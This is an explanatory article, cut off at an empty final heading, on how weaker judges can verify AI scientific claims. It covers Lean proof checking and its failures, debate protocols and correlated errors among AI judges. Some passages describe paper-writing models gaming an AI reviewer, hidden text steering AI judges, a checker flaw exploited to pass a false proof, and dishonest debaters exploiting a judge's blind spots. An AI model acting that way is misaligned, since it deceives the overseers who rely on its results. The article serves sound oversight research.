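# Overseeing AI scientific claims when checking them needs scarce expertise or new experiments

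## Why some AI scientific claims are costly to check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for a weaker overseer to accurately judge the work of a more capable AI system. The overseer, or judge, may be a person or a smaller AI model. This has become a practical problem in science, where AI systems now write proofs, design molecules and draft whole papers, and someone has to decide which results are true before other people build on them. Some claims are much harder to judge than others.

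The time needed to check an AI scientific claim varies widely, as two results that the AI company Anthropic published together in August 2026 show. In the first, its model Claude calculated the purity of a chemical sample from a contract laboratory's raw instrument files. Claude's answer was 96.4%, and the laboratory's own was 96.33%. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), this kind of analysis takes a chemist half an hour to an hour by hand, so a specialist who doubted the figure could check it quickly. In the second, Claude designed small proteins to bind to chosen target proteins. Nobody can confirm that a protein binds by studying its design, so two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, had to make and test the proteins, which takes weeks. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound.

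*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts two definitions of scalable oversight that fit these two cases fairly well. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, so the overseers may know too little to judge the work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds a condition that applies to both definitions: the oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

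Developers train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely, so training depends on someone being able to judge those answers. If the judge gives high scores to analyses that are convincing but wrong, the model learns to produce more of them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of automated scientists (AI systems that carry out several stages of research and write up the result). When a paper-writing model is trained on scores from a paired AI reviewer, it learns to match the reviewer's preferences in phrasing and section structure, and its scores can rise without its papers becoming more correct.

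Deployment also depends on judgement, because a laboratory has to decide whether to synthesise a compound and a hospital has to decide whether to start a trial. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Two limits on the judge

Some AI scientific claims are hard to check because the judge does not understand them well enough to see whether they hold. In other cases, the judge understands the claim and knows which test would settle it, but the test takes more time, money or material than anyone will spend. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies both problems, stating that human supervision scales badly when an agent works faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

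The only obstacle to checking the purity analysis is the knowledge it requires. Alongside that analysis, Claude read a spectrum in which each peak stands for one or more hydrogen atoms. It first concluded that four peaks had vanished after a chemical test, when only two had, and caught the mistake in a follow-up check. A chemist with the plot could also have caught it with little effort, but a judge who didn't know chemistry would have had no way to spot it.

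Anyone can understand the claim that a designed protein binds to another protein, but even the most experienced protein engineer has to send the design to a laboratory to test it. More knowledge of biochemistry would therefore not make the claim faster to check.

Some tasks require more knowledge than any single expert has. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting weaker judgements, in which each expert only rules out an answer, and combining them statistically. This helps when the missing knowledge is spread across several people, but it may be that nobody has it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that much of the theory of scalable oversight models an AI system as a faster computer than its judge, whereas the system's more likely advantage is that it has learned facts about the world that people have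 not. A judge can in principle check a long calculation piece by piece, but an unfamiliar fact about how a protein behaves can't be broken down in the same way, and checking it may require an experiment that takes scarce laboratory time.

The two limits have different remedies. The knowledge limit might be lifted by an AI assistant that explains the spectrum, or by debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Researchers measure such gains through sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise an AI system and experts then score how well the non-experts did. Neither remedy makes laboratory tests cheaper, so the cost limit remains unless tests become cheaper, budgets grow or researchers get better at choosing what to test.

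### The ladder of checking signals

Judges mostly rely on a signal that stands in for the truth of a claim, such as an instrument reading or a colleague's opinion. Ding and colleagues rank these signals on an eight-rung ladder. For each one, they ask whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and whether an AI system could pass it without being right.

Formal proofs are usually quick to check. A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical argument, written in a special language, step by step down to the axioms. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. A pass certifies that the theorem, as stated in the code, follows from the axioms. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one new checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Very long AI-written proofs need more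 computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how his computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He finished the check on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Formal checking can fail because of a bug in the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The file exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, through an unrelated flaw, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean now ships with several checkers, including con-leche,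 which comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, its creator, Breitner (2026), reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to.

Passing an executable test may not establish a scientific claim, because a correct output can have a wrong cause. Suppose an AI system proposes an equation to describe some physical measurements, and researchers test it on measurements they had held back. The test takes some computing time, and a pass shows that the equation predicts those data. But many equations may fit the same sample, and the test cannot identify the true law among them. A system that had already seen the held-back data would also score well.

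A reproduction reruns a published analysis with the same data and code to see whether the same result comes out, while a replication tests the claim again with new data or a new experiment. A reproduction can reveal an invented number or a missing step, but it requires run records that most automated scientists do not release. If the original data were skewed, a faithful reproduction will give the same skewed result. Only a replication can reveal that problem, and in the experimental sciences it usually requires new laboratory work.

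Physical measurement shows that a particular sample has a particular property. Measuring the protein designs took weeks of work, and nothing could substitute for it. Claude had already screened its candidates by computer for those predicted to bind, but nearly three-quarters of the designs it sent on did not bind in laboratory tests. Measurement can also fail. Anthropic could report no result for one further target because the target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately.

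A measurement can also leave the interesting part of a claim unchecked. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system beside a pattern of DNA repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 sequences, and *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them spotted the repeats by eye. Laboratory tests followed, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the system's function as unknown. No expert can yet tell a judge what the enzyme is for, and finding out will take more experiments.

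An expert's approval means that a trained person looked and found no error they could recognise. Each review takes hours or days, and few people are qualified to do it. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that explains its diagnosis from a chest X-ray. A reviewer can confirm that the shadow it points to is there and that the reasoning is not obviously faulty, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. They place experts below automatic tests because an AI system can influence an expert, who may adopt the system's framing instead of testing it. Reviewers can also miss errors by examining the wrong part of the work. In one experiment the survey describes, people who saw only the visible output of a coding agent never got it to complete a full task, because the faults lay in code they could not see.

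The weakest signal is an AI model's opinion of a result, often from the same model that produced it. This takes the least human effort, and at best it roughly matches what a person would have said. AI judges favour longer answers and their own work, and hidden text in a manuscript can steer their verdict. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own output. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, dates from 2023, and current models are far stronger, but this signal is still the weakest because the check is not independent of what it checks.

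A single piece of research usually contains some claims that are harder to check than others. An AI system that runs a telescope may choose where to point it, and the follow-up observation tests that choice but not what the system then writes about the meaning of a spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that the well-checked part tends to make the rest seem more credible. This also happens in mathematics.

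### What a proof checker settles

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of quantum computing. PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it.

The conjecture concerns a polynomial p of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in p when that bit flips, averaged over all possible inputs. Let v be the variance of p across inputs. The conjecture is that some bit always has influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

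PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains why this matters for quantum computers. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, substituting that bit's value into the polynomial, and repeating until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. Because there is an influential bit to read at each step, the number of reads grows only as a fixed power of T. So on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer such questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

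A Lean check shows that the argument is valid, even to judges who cannot follow it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because of the Lean certificate and because specialists have read and understood the proof. Four of those specialists had settled a special case in August and have since written a shorter exposition for other experts.

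People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its authors intended. In Buzzard's example, someone might formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and Lean will compile it as a statement. No proof of that version could pass, but a statement that is wrong in a different way, such as by being too weak, might well have a valid proof.

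An expert usually spots such slips quickly, but not always. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By the Xena post's count, the code in about 38 of those cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. Even when a proof has been checked in Lean, reading the definitions can take a lot of expert work. Another company's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them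 all carefully.

Checking a Lean proof does not necessarily check the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still stands if the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse a step of it cannot rely on the Lean proof to verify that argument.

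People must also judge whether a theorem matters, and they can be badly wrong even when the proof is sound. After PSI's announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the result rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and does not affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers.

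### Cheap claims and costly checks

Peer review developed partly to filter out unreliable papers. Ma (2026) argues in *Toward an Engineering of Science* that these papers have become easier to produce. A plausible paper used to require expertise and months of labour, which acted as a filter before any reviewer saw the result. AI removes most of the need for both but leaves the reviewer's work much as it was. The reviewer still has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions that the author left out and check that the evidence supports the claims. Each new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat that work.

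Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that the models behind the OpenAI release worked for about three hours on average per result. If a specialist took one week over each of the 722 papers, reading them all would take nearly fourteen years. DeMillo and Lipton object to the release on these grounds in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that the supply of attention for this is fixed. Their objection gives little reason to doubt the truth of a theorem that Lean has checked, but more reason to doubt that the check makes the theorem part of what mathematicians know. Friedman similarly believes results verified in Lean, but counts that as trust in an authority until he has studied the proof himself.

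Overloaded reviewers may also resort to a weaker check, quietly substituting a model's opinion for their own expert one. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

Better AI may also make checking easier, but Ma doubts that this will be enough, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers while a better checker still has to go through them one at a time, and paper mills will use whatever passes. Still, mathematics offers some evidence that AI can make checking easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean, which until recently took specialist skill. The AI produces the claim and its formal proof together, and a small independent program checks the proof.

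Few fields outside mathematics have a program that can check their claims. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, write that verifying a candidate in mathematics costs almost nothing, while each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, doubts that laboratory experiments and clinical trials can grow as fast as AI-generated hypotheses.

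AI can still make a laboratory's budget go further by raising the base rate, the share of untested claims that are true. In typical protein design campaigns, 10 to 15% of designs bind, so a laboratory tests seven to ten for every success. At Claude's rates of 23 to 35%, it tests three to five. The saving disappears if the number of candidates grows faster than the base rate, and candidates are easy to generate. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that Claude's agents identified 3,500 candidate systems in the enzyme search and narrowed them to 20 for further study.

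## What theory says a weak judge can verify

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent. Developers would have a system play many such games against a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go, and reward whichever side won.

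Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or winter temperatures. A full case for either place would cover every point and counterpoint, but a debate follows only one line of argument. If both sides choose their best moves, that line is evidence about all the others.

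The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about idealised players, but they treat this assumption as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

### What optimal play can decide

The theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible. Such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P on its own. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, the pair can handle the class NP. Sudoku is the usual example, since filling in a grid is much harder than checking a completed one.

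Adding an opponent further extends the range of questions a weak judge can verify. In a two-move debate, Alice wins if there is a statement she can make such that, for every reply Bob could give, the judge sides with her. Each additional move adds another "there is" or "for every" to that condition. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any question in the class PSPACE.

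PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The computer can reuse its memory, so it can run for exponential time if it needs to. For example, a program could find out who wins from a given position in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, by playing through every possible continuation on a single board, even though the number of continuations is astronomical.

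The proof is short because it relies on an older theorem, which shows that any PSPACE question can be written as one of these alternating sentences. Alice picks the moves that follow "there is", Bob picks those that follow "for every", and the judge evaluates the simple statement left at the end. Alice has a winning strategy if the sentence is true, and Bob has one if it is false. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE, but they argue that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system.

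### A claim that rests on 1,024 facts

Suppose the conclusion of an AI-written paper holds only if 1,024 elementary facts are all true, such as transcribed measurements, quotations from other papers and steps of arithmetic. The judge can check any one of them but doesn't have time to check them all.

The 1,024 facts are the tips of a binary tree, in which every branch splits in two. Alice claims that they are all true. Bob disagrees and names the half that he says contains an error. Alice must then defend those 512 facts, and Bob again names the half that he says contains an error. After ten choices a single fact remains, and the judge checks it. Alice wins if it is true, and otherwise Bob wins.

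When Alice's claim is true, every fact under it is true, so the final check supports her wherever Bob leads the debate. When the claim is false, at least one fact under it is false. If Bob knows where that fact is, he can choose the half of the tree containing it at each step until the judge checks it. The honest side therefore wins in both cases, and the judge checks only one fact. A judge who picked one fact at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single error.

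Only Bob has choices in this example, because the conclusion needs every fact. If either of two experiments could establish a point, Alice would choose which one to defend. Debate can also handle totals. To count the primes below some huge number, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep splitting the disputed half in the same way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

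Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. In the 1,024-fact debate, the judge reads eleven bits, one for each of Bob's ten choices and then one for a single fact. No protocol could use fewer than ten, because a judge who reads k bits, each time choosing where to look next, can follow at most 2^k routes, and those routes must reach all 1,024 facts.

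For harder questions, Alice writes out a whole calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. If the calculation has m steps, the judge reads about log₂ m bits to find the step Bob means and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to the judge's own procedure. They prove that, for every question debate can efficiently decide (a class slightly larger than PSPACE), the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit question, but the exact number depends on the judge's procedure. If the procedure's length were the cube of the question's, the bound would be a little over 60. The debaters in this proof, like those in the 2018 theorem, have unlimited computing power.

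### Flaws that neither side can find

If Bob's computing power is limited, he may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find her mistake. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. The security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on this difficulty.

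This is an *obfuscated argument*. If one fact in the 1,024-fact debate is false and Bob doesn't know which, he has to guess at each of the ten branches. His chance of reaching the error is then 1 in 1,024, no better than checking one fact at random. The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

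*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gets round the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If there is an error, Bob can always find it, because he can go through every step himself. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of times the judge consults human judgement stays constant however long the argument grows.

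People disagree, so the protocol also has a version for noisy judgements. Take a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she considers its methods clearly flawed, and predicts a 3/4 probability that a human rater would agree. Bob challenges this. A group of raters then judges the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

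The number of ratings depends on K, a measure of how much the final answer can shift when the probabilities behind individual judgements shift slightly. The number grows with the square of K, so the protocol needs the fewest ratings when small shifts in those probabilities have little effect on the answer. Even then, a constant number of ratings can be large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written samples the disputed judgement about 20 million times, although proofs of this kind rarely try to minimise such numbers.

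Writing the argument is the heavier burden. A programmer working under these rules would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Some true claims may be impossible to justify in writing at a feasible length, especially those an AI system has learned from patterns in data instead of working out step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

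The 2025 protocol brings back the short path down the tree but changes Bob's task. Alice, now the *prover*, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, now the *estimator*, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error only if she gets the direction right. At each level, the protocol compares the probability Bob gave for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. At the bottom, human judgement replaces his probabilities.

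In the earlier example, one of the 1,024 facts is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that the whole claim is false because it contains exactly one error, which could be anywhere. He therefore gives each half of the tree a 50% chance of being sound, each quarter 75%, and each single fact 99.9%. These estimates are consistent at every level, so Alice finds no inconsistency to exploit. When she picks a fact, the judge almost certainly finds that it is true, and Bob's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point. He loses almost nothing for this error, whereas under the older rules he would have lost the debate.

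Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who uses only moderately more computing than she does and whose probabilities, on average over the questions, she cannot tell from the truth. The computing Bob needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so Alice must split her claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes one published attempt at such training, in which small language models settled into degenerate strategies.

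A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic. Suppose all 1,024 facts are true, but Bob insists that one is false and that it could be any of them. Alice picks a fact, the judge confirms it, and she gains a tenth of a percentage point. An honest Alice does slightly better on average than one who is hiding an error, but it would take about a thousand debates to notice the difference.

The protocol therefore guarantees a worthwhile reward for true claims only when the argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, and the errors fall in the most damaging pattern. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ times e. A small ρ means the conclusion can still be right when some subclaims are wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026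 revision corrected.

Suppose that 600 of 900 trials find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the trials support it. A critic would have to reverse at least 150 of the 600, or a quarter of them, to undo the majority, so ρ is 4. If the claim needed all 900 trials to be right, a single reversal would make it false, and ρ would be 900. The 1,024-fact paper likewise needs every fact to be right, so it is as unstable as an argument of its shape can be.

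When an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice, so the judge remains protected from false claims. But an honest Alice may also lose, so the judge may reject a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where one wrong step invalidates a proof, and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. Much of empirical science might suit prover-estimator debate, but a paper whose result depends on one decisive measurement would not.

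### When nobody has run the experiment

All these debates end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge cannot be a lie. For example, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

The theory models this requirement as an *oracle*, an imaginary black box that answers any permitted question in one step. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent both human judgement and what they call responses from nature, such as observations and other real-world data. Their theorems count how often the judge consults the oracle and assume that it answers. A rater's opinion that takes a minute and a laboratory test that takes weeks each count as one query.

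Suppose one of the 1,024 facts is that a newly designed protein binds to its target, and nobody has tested it. If the debate narrows to that fact, the judge has nothing to look up, but the debate has still helped by reducing the dispute to one experiment. If a laboratory can afford to run it, the judge can decide the whole claim from the result. Otherwise the judge cannot settle that fact, and more argument from either side will not help.

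Missing experiments also make the debaters weaker. In the proofs, Alice and Bob can consult the oracle too. The justification is that a well-trained model can predict what a human rater would say. Predicting what a protein will do is harder, as the failure of most of Claude's screened designs showed. If 50 of the 1,024 facts were such untested predictions, Bob might well know that some were false without knowing which, and the result would be an unintentional obfuscated argument.

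Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express uncertainty, but its guarantee for true claims holds only if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim. If she is only guessing about the protein, she may lose even if she is right. For a laboratory, rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it leaves the laboratory no surer whether the claim is true.

### A judge who repeats the same mistake

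The proofs also assume that the judge's errors have no pattern. Random errors do limited harm because asking more raters averages them out. More raters don't correct a systematic error, since chemists who learned the same wrong rule will all misread the same spectrum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the oracle gives wrong answers to some fixed set of questions.

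The 1,024-fact tree shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the judge consistently gets 1% of the facts wrong. A random spot check would land on one of them about 1% of the time. But a dishonest Bob attacking a true claim has about ten such facts to choose from and needs to steer the debate to only one. If he knows which ones they are, he wins every time. Because debaters steer the judge to a particular fact, an honest one can expose an error, but a dishonest one can exploit the judge's mistakes.

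Researchers call this *judge hacking*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro, Mester and colleagues went on to test juries of people and of AI models. A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, which depends on how well the judge assesses the particular claims a debater can reach. The debater will look for the ones the judge assesses worst.

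The case for juries is that a majority can be right more often than any one juror. If three jurors each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven jurors the figure is 92%. But if all eleven make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one juror, and adding more helps only if the new ones make different mistakes.

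AI jurors seem to make many of the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between jurors' errors on the LLMBar test, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula for correlated samples, eleven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent errors would predict, so using models from several companies is not enough to make their errors independent.

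### Questioning a single model

Most people who use AI systems ask one model for an answer and then question it, with no second system arguing the other side. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this can justify believing the answer. In their protocol, the claim stays fixed while a human reviewer chooses checks and the model supplies the details for each one. Each passed check adds evidence. The reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

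For every check, the guarantee requires an upper limit on how often a false claim would pass, however cleverly the model answered, and an upper limit on how often the reviewer would carry out the check wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with both limits and enough checks, the reviewer can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below any chosen level.

Random selection is one way to guarantee a weak judge a minimum chance of catching an error. If a conference schedule with J requirements contains a conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random will expose a conflict with a probability of at least 1/J. The model's eloquence doesn't affect this probability, because the model doesn't choose which requirement the organiser checks.

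The same method shows how much a second debater helps. A judge checking facts at random would need to check 973 of 1,024 to have a 95% chance of catching a single error. An honest opponent who knew the error could point the judge to it, and one check would be enough. Random checking works much better when errors are common. If at least 10% of a false claim's facts would be wrong, 29 checks give the judge at least a 95% chance of catching an error.

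More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. A reviewer who does each check correctly 99% of the time would complete all 29 without error only about 75% of the time, and so would reject about a quarter of true claims. Tired reviewers would do worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of checks large enough to catch false claims but small enough for a person to complete reliably.

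Splitting a task into small checks can help a weak judge. A reviewer who verifies the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers) by redoing the whole multiplication will probably make a mistake somewhere. Freivalds' method instead multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work and misses a wrong product at most half the time. The chance that five such checks all miss it is at most 1 in 32. Zhang and colleagues analyze an example of this kind, using assumed figures for how demanding each task is. They find that five small checks meet their targets and one full multiplication with the same total effort does not.

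They also ran simulations in which a second AI model played the reviewer. Answers that this reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The theorem gives no assurance here, because there is no known limit on how often a false answer would get past a model's questions. A scientist who questions an AI system about its theory of a disease usually has no such limit either. The replies may suggest what to test, but under the protocol they are clarification rather than evidence unless the scientist can say how often a false theory would get past each question.

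## How many claims a limited checking budget can certify

A laboratory or journal usually has a batch of claims to judge. Most of them may be false, and its checks miss some errors. Doctors face the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease, and the same arithmetic applies to scientific claims.

The value of a check depends on the base rate of true claims in the batch and on two properties of the check itself. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the check accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. Together the three numbers give the share of accepted claims that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

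share true = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 10% are true, and a check has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The check accepts 80 of the 100 true claims and 90 of the 900 false ones, so only 47% of the accepted claims are true. If only 1% of the claims were true, the same check would accept 8 true claims and 99 false ones, and about 7% of the accepted claims would be true.

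Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The check gets 890 of the 1,000 claims right, but a judge who rejected everything would get 900 right and find no true claims. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough either. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out that a patient with a positive test result needs to know the chance of being ill, but researchers often report sensitivity and specificity instead, partly because these are easier to measure. Developers can measure both for an AI claim checker on questions with known answers. The base rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how the claims arose. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) treats it as a property of how a field picks hypotheses to test. A system that makes bold guesses will have a lower base rate than one that makes cautious guesses.

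A check also saves expert time. In the same example, experts who read only the accepted claims read 2.1 for each true one they find, compared with 10 if they read the whole batch. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, argue that when true claims are rare, a designer should first cap the share of true claims the check may reject, at 5% for instance, and then raise specificity as far as possible. In their tests on mathematics problems, taking more votes from the same model soon stopped helping. Having the model list possible errors and then examine each one separately left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read than voting did.

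### Second checks and shared blind spots

A second check with the same error rates, applied to the 170 accepted claims, leaves 64 true ones and 9 false ones, so about 88% of the remaining claims are true. Each check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the share of true claims it accepts divided by the share of false claims it accepts, here 0.8/0.1, or 8. The odds go from 1:9 to 8:9 and then to 64:9. Together, the two checks reject 36 of the 100 true claims.

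This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. The errors of the AI juries in the LLMBar test were far from independent, and so are those of leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the two checks in the example had that correlation on both true and false claims, about 73 true claims and 54 false ones would pass both checks, so only 57% of the accepted claims would be true, instead of 88%.

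Even unanimous agreement among models can mislead. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the "errors" may be fair disagreements, since Kohli chose to include sentences on which people differ. At the average correlation in this test, 0.39, no number of such judges could provide more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

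Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a panel that combined the two did slightly worse than the three leading models alone. A laboratory measurement is a better second check on a scientific claim than another reading of the paper, because it can be accurate and is unlikely to miss the same errors as the first reading.

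### Picking the best of many runs

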